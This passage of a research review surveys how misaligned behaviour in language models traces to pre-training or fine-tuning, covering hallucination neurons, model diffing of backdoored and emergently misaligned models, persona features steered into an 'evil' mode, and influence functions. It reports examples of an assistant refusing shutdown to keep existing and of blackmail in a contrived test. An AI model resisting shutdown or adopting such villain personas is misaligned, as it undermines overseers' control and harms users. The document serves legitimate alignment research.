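### Hallucination neurons in the base model

False claims allow a more direct test, because base models make them too. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a model is about to state a falsehood, then checked whether the same neurons predicted falsehoods in the model before instruction tuning.

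They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Using GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the actual answer, they calculated each neuron's share of its layer's output at those words:

share = |a_i w_i| / |sum of a_k w_k over all neurons k in the layer|

They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these shares, with a penalty that drives most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-neurons. They made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of the six models, and Llama 3.1 8B had only about nine.

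The classifiers were right on 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, half of which were wrong. Classifiers built from the same number of random neurons were right on 56% to 68%. The method also worked on biomedical questions and, for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. Llama 3.1 8B's classifier was right on 43.1% of those, which is worse than guessing.

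Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading context, give up a correct answer when challenged or comply with a harmful request. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, and that making up an answer is one form of it.

To find out when the H-neurons had formed, the team applied the classifiers unchanged to the base models and measured how often a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one. The rate was clearly above the 50% expected from guessing in all six models, and it exceeded 86% on trivia in the two Mistral models. The team also ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The H-neurons in Mistral Small had an average rank of about 0.97,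 so they were among the neurons that tuning had changed least.

The evidence is weaker for the other models. The team reports averages above 0.58 for the Gemma and Llama models, where neurons picked at random would average 0.5. Random neurons also beat guessing in the tuned models, so some of the base models' success may not depend on these particular neurons. The team changed the activations only in tuned models. The results therefore support the claim that a signal for false answers exists after pre-training, but do not show that the same neurons cause false answers in a base model.

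Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons arise because predicting the next token rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. If so, the cause would be the training objective more than any particular set of documents.

### Comparing each neuron with its earlier version

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so neuron 770 in layer 19 has an obvious counterpart in the earlier version. A comparison of neurons therefore needs no dictionary, and can separate two kinds of change exactly. If a neuron's activation goes from a to a′ and its output vector from w to w′, the change in what it adds to the residual stream is

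a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The term (a′ − a)w is the change from using the old output vector more or less than before, and a′(w′ − w) is the change from replacing it with a new one. Suppose the activation rises from 0.5 to 2.0 and the output vector, of length 1, changes by 0.01. The first term then has a length of 1.5 and the second a length of 0.02, so nearly all the change comes from greater use of a vector already in the original model. The activation may have risen because the neuron's own gate and input vectors changed or because earlier layers now send it different inputs. A researcher can tell these apart by also comparing the gate and input vectors between the two models.

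Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pre-training. Their comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and some of their methods used only the models' weights.

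They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which matches what Lee and colleagues found for toxicity.

How much reuse a researcher finds can depend on how the fine-tuning worked. DPO penalises drifting from the starting model, which probably helps explain why its weights move so little. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* examines emergent misalignment in models whose fine-tuning changed only the MLP's output weights, through a rank-1 LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method adds a multiple of one learned vector b to the output vector of every neuron in the layer:

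w_i′ = w_i + c_i b

Here fine-tuning did change what the neurons write, and all the new output points along b, whichever neurons are active. The author considers a single neuron too small to change anything in these models, and tests attention heads and chunks of the MLP instead. In a case like this, b is a more natural unit than any neuron. b may still match a direction the original model already used for villains, and a researcher can check this by comparing b with that model's features.

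### When both stages are responsible

If pre-training formed the persona features and fine-tuning on the medical examples increased their use, then both stages contributed to the medical model's misalignment.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on harmful medical answers has a misalignment rate of 25%, and replacing those answers with sound ones brings the rate to zero. Suppose also that the same harmful fine-tuning would produce a rate of only 5% in a model whose pre-training contained no text about villains. By the counterfactual standard, the fine-tuning data accounts for 25 percentage points and the text about villains for 20. These add up to 45 points, more than the total effect of 25, because the behaviour depends on the two together and removing either one removes most or all of it. It therefore makes no sense to divide the effect into shares that add up to 100%.

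A developer who has to repair the medical model should replace the medical data, which takes far less compute than another pre-training run. But nothing in the medical examples connects bad advice about drugs to hostile remarks about marriage, so a developer who wants to know why one led to the other has to look at pre-training.

The claim that both stages contributed can still be wrong. One test is to hold the persona features in the fine-tuned model at their activations from before fine-tuning. If the misalignment almost disappears, fine-tuning worked mainly by increasing the use of those features. If most of it remains, other units matter more, as Yang and colleagues found when they ran this test on toxic neurons. Some behaviours depend much more on one stage. A base model that already states falsehoods did not learn to do so from instruction tuning, and a backdoor triggered by a random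 string of letters must come from the fine-tuning data, even if the response it triggers relies on neurons formed during pre-training.

Researchers can also compare training stages without looking inside the model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits of Google's Gemini that appear after supervised fine-tuning alone, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They swapped parts of the fine-tuning process between Gemini and OLMo, and traced both traits largely to the teacher model, which wrote the training answers. This is stronger evidence about the stage than a shift in activations, because it comes from retraining. It also makes it harder to attribute a trait to either pre-training or fine-tuning, since the trait may come from the training of a different model.

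### What a comparison can miss

An SAE trained before fine-tuning will either leave any new unit out of its reconstruction or represent that unit as a mixture of existing features. Studies that use such an SAE are therefore likely to find reuse whether or not a new unit has formed. The evidence from GPT-4o and the open-weight models has this limitation, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the weights themselves.

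Researchers at Anthropic have tried two remedies. Stage-wise diffing, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts from the old SAE and trains it further on the new data or the new model, to see which features change. They present it as preliminary work. The other remedy, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes, is a crosscoder, a single dictionary learned from both models at once. Each feature j has one activation f_j but two vectors, d_j for the old model and e_j for the new one, and training penalises

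f_j × (|d_j| + |e_j|)

Adding the two lengths separately discourages a feature from having a vector in a model that doesn't need it. If |e_j| is 1, giving the feature a vector of length 0.1 in the old model raises the penalty by 10%. With the combined length √(|d_j|² + |e_j|²), it would raise it by only 0.5%. After training, features with a substantial vector only in the new model are candidates for units that fine-tuning created. The penalty might make a weakly shared feature look exclusive to one model, so candidates still need checking.

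Averages can hide rare behaviour. If a unit's activation rises by 10 whenever a trigger appears, but only one in every 1,000 texts contains the trigger, the average shift is 0.01 and the unit will probably rank far down the list. If no text contains the trigger, the unit may not appear on the list at all. Goodfire looks for rare behaviour in the outputs instead, by exaggerating the difference between the two models' predictions while the new model writes. This makes unusual behaviour easier to find, but it cannot show how often the unmodified model misbehaves.

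### Test models that may be too easy to diagnose

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave in order to test methods for finding out why. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this makes the models unrealistically easy to diagnose. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models are a reason to suspect that it does.

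*The Model Organism Lottery* compares models trained by different methods to have the same unusual habit, in families with names such as CakeBake, ItalianFood and MilitarySubmarine. It tests whether an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can identify the habit from prompts unrelated to it. The oracle's success varied substantially with the training method, even though the habit was equally strong in all the models of a family. An interpretability method that succeeds on one model organism may therefore have benefited from how that model was trained. The experiment concerns activation oracles and harmless habits, so it does not show how much easier the persona features were to find.

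Another problem, raised in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, is that training in a bad behaviour may damage a model in unrelated ways, leaving it less coherent and less capable. Differences between that model and the original would then partly reflect the damage. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a good test model should reliably show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce text and activations without obvious oddities on ordinary prompts. According to its review of earlier work, the reported results for a well-known set of models with emergent misalignment include the rate of the behaviour and some information on general ability, but nothing on whether the models' activations remained natural.

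The training data is often unrealistic too. Vetter and colleagues' harmful set contained only bad answers, whereas a real dataset is more likely to mix some bad examples into mostly good ones. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, and found that emergent misalignment still occurred after training on mostly good data but was much rarer. Any villain feature would probably shift less as well, so a ranking that puts it near the top for the medical model might miss it in a model trained on such a mixture.

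## Finding pre-training documents by what activates a unit

The villain feature in the medical model seems to have existed before the harmful fine-tuning, so the text it was learned from is probably in the pre-training data. One way to look for that text is to run documents through the model and see which ones activate the feature most strongly. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with OpenAI's pre-training data. The documents that most strongly activated the toxic persona feature contained quotes from morally questionable characters.

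### Ranking a corpus by activation

The researcher starts with a unit that steering has shown to affect the behaviour. They run each document through the model, record the unit's activation f at each of the document's T tokens, and usually take the mean:

score = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_T) / T

They then sort the documents by score and read the ones at the top. The procedure is the same for neurons, SAE features and directions, though both searches described here used SAE features.

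Ranking by the maximum activation would give a different list. Suppose two pages each have 1,000 tokens. The first mentions a villain once, with an activation of 50 at that token and zero everywhere else. The second is a villain's monologue, with an activation of 2 at 300 tokens and zero elsewhere. The first page has the higher maximum (50 against 2), but the monologue has the higher mean (0.6 against 0.05). Vetter and colleagues chose the mean because it reflects the document as a whole, but it penalises long documents. If the same monologue appeared in a chapter of 10,000 tokens, the chapter's mean would be 0.06, even though a model trained on the chapter would be trained on the same 300 tokens.

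### The web pages that activate persona features

Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidate features across their four models by reading descriptions of the ones that had shifted most. They steered a well-behaved model with each candidate and counted a result only if at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. About a fifth of the candidates produced misaligned answers. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same lists of shifted features, and these almost never produced misaligned answers. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's argument against choosing features by shift alone.

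The strongest feature was in Google's Gemma 3 27B, where it responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The steered model presented itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The 62% comes from the most effective steering strength the team found, so the feature may have had a smaller effect in the medical model. Steering the medical model away from the feature, which is more informative about that model, reduced its misalignment rate from 35% to 5.4%.

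Next, the team ranked a million web pages for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The pages came from Dolma 3, the open corpus used to train OLMo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. This sampling ensures that every topic is represented, but it means the ranking can't show how common high-ranking pages are in a real training set.

Many of the top pages concerned villains, domination or harmful agency. They included fan pages about fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone in blogs and opinion pieces on many subjects. For some features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top 1,000 pages, so a filter that removed whole topics would miss most of those pages.

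A page can rank highly without being about what the feature's name suggests. Few pages of adult content activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly. Some, such as coercive role-play, matched the feature's theme. Others seem to have ranked highly because adult advertising uses urgent calls to action.

### Training on the retrieved pages

To check the ranking, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top pages for one of its features, with "Tell me about this" as the user's request and the page as the answer. This raised the average activation of 21 of the 23 features, and eight rose enough to rank among the 200 most amplified. Training on random pages might also raise some of these features, since almost any web page differs from an assistant's usual answer.

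The team then tested whether the pages could cause emergent misalignment. For three of the features, they took the top 50,000 pages and had language models score them for quality and for how far they normalised harmful behaviour. A language model also wrote a question that each page could plausibly answer. After another round of scoring, they kept 1,000 question-page pairs per feature and made two training sets from them. For the first set, GPT-4o mini removed web clutter and edited each page to read as a direct reply, with instructions to preserve its content and tone. For the second, it used each page only as a starting point for writing a new question and answer.

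These are the results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 examples and the higher learning rate, along with those for random pages.

| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, from retrieved pages | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, from random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, seeded from retrieved pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, seeded from random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

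Training on the human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models tested. At low learning rates the models stayed aligned, and at high ones they often became incoherent. Retrieved pages had a larger effect than random ones in Gemma 3 but a slightly smaller effect in Gemma 2 and Llama, so any effect of their content is hard to distinguish from noise.

The synthetic pairs had a clearer effect, and the choice of seed pages seemed to matter. In pooled results from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with retrieved seed pages as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The true uncertainty is larger, because the answers came from eight questions and each model was trained with a single random seed. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the retrieved content accounts for most of the effect.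 Its share is about 62% in the table, but only 40% in Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, where the rate of misaligned answers was 6.25% with retrieved pages and 3.75% with random ones.

The comparison may also overstate how much the ranking contributes. The retrieved pages had been through the scoring for harmful content, whereas the random ones were an unsorted sample. A classifier that searched the whole corpus for harmful text, without using any feature, might have found seeds that worked just as well. Results across models also suggest that the pairs' effect depends only loosely on which model's feature was used to find the seeds. Pairs seeded from Gemma 3's feature produced a rate of up to 10.83% in Gemma 2, whereas pairs from Gemma 2's own feature reached 7.08%.

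### Why the synthetic answers worked

Format may be part of the explanation, since instruction-tuned models are trained on questions followed by direct answers, and web pages don't have that format. But putting text into that format is not enough by itself, because the human-written pages also came with questions and GPT-4o mini had edited them into replies.

The wording could matter instead. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data caused emergent misalignment, though that may only reflect which datasets researchers have tried. Text written by a language model is probably closer to what the fine-tuned model would already write. Training on it may therefore change the content of the answers without disrupting their style, which is consistent with the low rates of incoherence.

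The team also suggests that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant. A model trained on a fan page about a villain may only learn to write fan pages. But if it is trained on answers in which an assistant recommends manipulation in its own voice, the simplest thing to learn is that the assistant is a villain. This would explain how a thousand examples can have such broad effects, since they would only need to link the assistant to a character the model had already learned in pre-training.

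Two further training sets could help separate these explanations. If attaching the persona to the assistant matters more, harmful advice that people wrote in answer to questions should cause misalignment, and model-written descriptions of villains should not. If the wording matters more, the results should be reversed.

These results provide little evidence about where the villain feature came from, because the experiments started with finished models that already had it. Text that failed to make such a model misaligned could still have helped form the feature during pre-training, and text that did make one misaligned may not have helped form it.

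### Activating a feature and forming it

A piece of fan fiction about an obscure villain might appear once in the corpus, near the end of pre-training, when the model already has a well-formed villain feature that responds strongly to the story. The story may rank first out of a million documents, yet removing it from the training data would leave the feature as it was.

Activation depends on what the finished model can detect, whereas training changes the weights in response to prediction errors. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, the training step pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. Early in training, p might be 0.01, which makes this factor 0.99. If the model later gives the same token a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, about a hundred times smaller. The villain feature may therefore be most active on text where the model has learned to predict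 villains well and has the least left to learn.

Documents that shaped a feature may also rank low. A villain feature presumably builds on simpler ones for lying, threats and quoted speech, and the model could have learned those from court reports or children's stories.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined when persona directions form, using 17 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B from different points in pre-training. The study used directions rather than SAE features or neurons. It found the direction for "evil" by having each version continue descriptions of a character who means harm and of a harmless one. A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could steer even the finished assistant model. The effect of steering each version with its own direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens. The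 direction may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

If 1,000 villain pages were spread evenly through OLMo 3's pre-training, the model would have seen about two of them by the time the direction appeared. The rest could not have created the direction, though they could have refined it. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they changed a good deal later.

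It is also possible that no small group of documents matters much. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads that copy repeated patterns kept developing even when they masked 95% of the training samples in the crucial period. Whether persona features also form through the combined effect of many documents is unknown.

### Matching the words of an answer

A researcher can also search the training data for the words of an answer, without using any unit inside the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo models over all their training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in that data. To avoid stock phrases, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. It would keep 23 stretches from an answer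 of 458 tokens, the average length in the paper's tests. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the prompt and the answer.

A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the system has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Ranking by activation is far slower. Running a million pages through Gemma 3 27B took Vetter and colleagues about eight days, so 3.2 billion documents would take about 70 years on the same hardware.

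OLMoTrace also searches the model's own training data, including its fine-tuning data, so it needs no stand-in corpus. In one example, it matched a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair to web pages with the same wording, which a user could open to check the claim. Word-for-word matching works well for facts and distinctive phrases. It is less suited to the medical model's hostile remarks because, unlike an activation search, it cannot find the same attitude in entirely different words.

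Matching the wording does not identify a cause either, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between matching a fact and influencing the model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and looked for sentences related to 5,415 facts. A standard keyword search was best at finding sentences that stated the fact, but sentences chosen by a gradient-based method did more to raise the model's probability of the right answer after one more training step on them. Many of the influential texts did not state the fact but supported it indirectly, for example by making a common name more likely. The two methods' results became more similar as models grew and trained for longer.

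### Changing the pre-training data

A few studies have applied the counterfactual standard to pre-training by training models from scratch on different data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the data changed a model's internal representation of toxicity. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of each version's data.

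The team measured the representation by training probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. The probes detected toxic text slightly better on average in the model with the most 4chan posts, and more of that model's heads yielded especially accurate probes. The team also trained probes on the residual stream and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction. About 11 were toxic in the model with 4chan data and 6 in the model without. So the posts sharpened a representation that had partly formed without them. 4chan posts would probably also strongly activate the toxicity direction in the model that never trained on them, although they played no part in forming it.

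Models trained on more toxic data produced more toxic output by default. But when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate share of 4chan posts became less toxic than the one trained on none. Removing every page that activates a harmful feature might therefore make a model harder to correct.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text. One model had the unfiltered data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which affected about 9% of documents. The other two had the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total,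 about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

In the test, each model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action as an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, while another 1,503 had no matching documents. The figures are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning as an assistant.

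| Pre-training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Removing text about AI helped, but adding text about misaligned AI made only a small difference, and only on questions those documents covered. Choosing at random would give 50%, so rates of 45% and 51% could partly reflect guessing.

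The benefit persisted after later training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the unfiltered model 34%. Even the model with added bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would be similar to what happened with the 4chan posts.

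The good examples also worked when they came late. Without that prompt, the model trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after all its training. A model trained on less than a tenth as many, all added in the last 1% of the base model's training, made them 15.2% of the time. This need not conflict with persona directions appearing early in OLMo 3, because late documents could change which character the model associates with an AI assistant even if the characters formed much earlier.

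These experiments show that pre-training text can cause differences in alignment, which ranking documents by activation cannot show. But they do not explain the medical model. Tice and colleagues did not examine units, and they tested two-way choices, which are quite different from open-ended questions. They also found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning, so text about AI may have little to do with why bad medical advice spreads to other subjects. Their blocklist also did not target text about human villains.

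Testing the villain pages directly would take at least two pre-training runs, one with the pages and one without, each followed by the same medical fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, too much for them to repeat any run with a different random seed.

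## Finding training examples by their influence on a unit

When retraining would take too much compute, influence functions can use gradients to estimate its result. Unlike an activation score, an influence score depends on how training on a document would change the weights, so a document that the model already predicts well should get a low score even if it strongly activates the unit.

### Deriving the score

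Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise R(θ), the average loss over N documents. At the minimum, R has a slope of zero with respect to every weight. Suppose a researcher gives one document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on that document. The minimum moves to new weights θ′, where

∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists the slope for every weight. Near the old minimum, ∇R(θ′) is approximately H(θ′ − θ). H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes when each weight moves. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

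θ′ − θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Now let f be a number that represents a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The dot product of ∇f with the movement of the weights gives the change in f, and dividing by ε gives the influence of the document:

I = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

A positive score predicts that giving the document more weight would raise f. Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing the document entirely corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the formula predicts that these two changes would have effects of equal size in opposite directions.

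With only one weight, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the loss. If the document's slope is −2 and the curvature is 4, the weight moves by 0.5 for each unit of ε. If the curvature is 0.5, the weight moves by 4. When the curvature is high, moving the weight would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so one document cannot move it far.

The formula covers only small changes in a document's weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that its scores don't predict what happens when a different example replaces the original.

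### Approximating the Hessian

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The inverse might not exist anyway, because some combinations of weights in a large network can change without affecting the loss, which gives a curvature of zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some curvatures can be negative.

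Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvatures, then added a small constant to every curvature so that none is zero. With these changes, the score estimates how the weights would move if training continued from where it stopped, with extra emphasis on the document and a penalty for changing the model's weights or outputs on other data. It no longer estimates the effect of full retraining.

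To make the calculation feasible, they used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For example, one weight matrix in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B connects 4,096 numbers in the residual stream to 14,336 neurons. It has 58.7 million weights, so the full table of their curvatures would have about 3.4 million billion entries. EK-FAC ignores interactions between this matrix and the rest of the model. It also starts by assuming that the matrix's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. The large table is then a product of two much smaller ones, a 4,096 by 4,096 table for the inputs and a 14,336 by 14,336 table for the output gradients. Together they have about 222 million entries, and the large table can be inverted by inverting each of them.

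The independence assumption is often inaccurate, so EK-FAC corrects part of the error. The two small tables define a set of directions in which the weights can move. EK-FAC keeps these directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one using gradients from individual examples.

Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the modified form of retraining, using small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older method that can need thousands of steps for each behaviour. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the Hessian. However, they did not test how well the modified form matches real retraining.

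### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had about 300 million. EK-FAC still requires a gradient for every candidate document, and calculating them for the whole corpus would take as much computation as pre-training. The researchers therefore searched a sample of at least 10 million passages, processing many prompts together, or used a keyword search to narrow the corpus to 10,000 passages for each prompt.

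In one prompt, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it wants to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words with this answer but not its subject, including one in which a governing coalition had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Influence scores can therefore identify text that shares a theme with the answer but little of its wording, at least in large models.

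Influence on the answers was spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages contributed between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. Reversing the order of a passage's key phrases reduced its influence almost to zero, which supports the idea that a model learns the two directions of a fact separately.

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the total influence is a sum with one term for each layer:

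I = I(layer 1) + I(layer 2) + … + I(last layer)

On average, influence was spread evenly over the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, but it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

Restricting the calculation to some of the layers changed which passages ranked highest. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passage using only the upper third of the layers was about consumer price indices in India. Using only the middle third, it was a list of economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and house prices, that didn't name the index.

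Grosse and colleagues considered only MLP weights and pre-training data. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the models they analysed were smaller and had only been pre-trained. Their results therefore bear on where a model could have learned to write such an answer, but do not explain why the assistant gave it rather than another.

### Restricting the calculation to one unit

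In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues narrow the calculation from a layer to a single unit. They replace the behaviour f with a probe, here meaning a number that measures how well the unit does its job, and they count only changes to the unit's own weights:

I_unit = −∇_u L(z)ᵀ H_u⁻¹ ∇_u f

The subscript u means that the gradients and the Hessian cover only those weights. This takes much less compute than computing them for the whole model, but it can change the ranking of documents.

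Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b. Only a belongs to the neuron, while b belongs to an earlier layer that feeds it. The curvatures are 2 for a and 1 for b, with no interaction between them, and the probe f has a gradient of (1, 1). Dividing the probe's gradient by the curvatures gives H⁻¹∇f = (0.5, 1). Document A has the gradient (−2, 1) and document B has (−1, −3), so their influences through both weights are

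A: −(−2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) = 0

B: −(−1 × 0.5 − 3 × 1) = 3.5

Counting only the neuron's weight removes the second term from each sum.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through both weights | 0 | 3.5 |
| Influence through the neuron's weight | 1 | 0.5 |

Document B raises the probe far more, but nearly all of its effect comes through the earlier layer. Document A raises the probe through the neuron's own weight and lowers it by the same amount through the earlier layer. A researcher who used only the neuron's weight would rank A first, even though the formula predicts that removing A would leave the probe unchanged.

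For an MLP neuron, Chen and colleagues suggest using its activation on chosen prompts as the probe, and its input and output weights as the unit's weights. But a neuron's activation at a given token does not depend on its output vector, so the gradient of the probe with respect to that vector is zero. If the calculation treats the input and output weights as independent, as EK-FAC normally does, documents that changed only the output vector will get a score of zero. A better probe for tracing an insult would be the neuron's direct effect on the insult's logit, which depends on both the activation and the output vector.

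The method suits SAE features less well than neurons, whose weights are adjusted during the language model's training. Chen and colleagues suggest using a feature's weights in the sparse autoencoder, but the language model's training never adjusted those weights. To find the documents that led the model to represent villains, a researcher would need to measure the feature's activation and take gradients over the model's own weights. A direction in activation space has no weights of its own, so it requires the same approach.

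### Retraining tests on attention heads

Chen and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. A previous-token head reads from the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text, it promotes "B" when "A" appears again. To probe an induction head, the team gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how much the head added to the logit of the correct next token.

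They trained the models from scratch, saved them often, and scored the samples from the period in which each head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples from 1,000 training steps. They then repeated that part of the training with up to about a tenth of the samples changed. Cancelling the weight updates from the highest-scoring samples made the heads form more slowly, and inserting extra copies of those samples made them form faster. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

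Many of the top samples for induction heads contained long repeated structures, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. To check whether repetition alone explained the result, the team built a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated two- and three-token phrases, subject area and other properties. The control set had a weaker effect than the samples chosen by influence.

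A simpler probe, which measured whether the induction head attended to the right earlier token but not the head's output, selected samples that had less effect on the head's formation. This is a good reason to include a neuron's output in its probe as well.

The documents were more specific to a function than to a unit. Samples that scored highly for one induction head had roughly ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on most other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some heads while strengthening others. If neurons behave the same way, the documents that shaped one neuron may also have shaped every other neuron with the same function. That would help a researcher trace a behaviour to training data, but it would not justify saying that the documents created one particular neuron.

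The top-ranked samples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. The altered models eventually reached similar scores, which fits the finding that the heads still developed when the team masked 95% of the samples. Samples from earlier or later in training also worked as replacements for those from the period in which the heads formed. Many documents must therefore have been able to produce the same effect.

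These experiments support the method for small models and two well-understood types of attention head. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply it to neurons but report no experiments on neurons, and none of their tests involve toxic, false or otherwise unaligned text. For OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they computed scores and read the top samples but did not retrain the models. Scoring took 384 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours for the larger model, so retraining is a bigger obstacle than scoring. For SAE features, they also only read the top samples, which contained mathematical notation for one feature and many line breaks for another.

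For persona features, it matters at which point in training influence is calculated. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the formula only describes small movements around the current weights. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using checkpoints saved while an attention head was forming. Tracing the origins of the "evil" direction in OLMo 3 would require checkpoints from very early in pre-training. At that stage a model is far from a minimum of the loss, which breaks the assumption behind the formula, so the scores would need retraining tests to support them.

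### Influence that passes through earlier layers

Chen and colleagues count only a document's direct influence on a unit, through the unit's own weights. A document can also influence the unit indirectly, by changing the inputs it receives from earlier units. They leave out indirect influence partly because it is hard to interpret. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head, so training on a repeated pattern may improve both. Adding up the influence along the whole path makes it unclear how much of the score belongs to each head.

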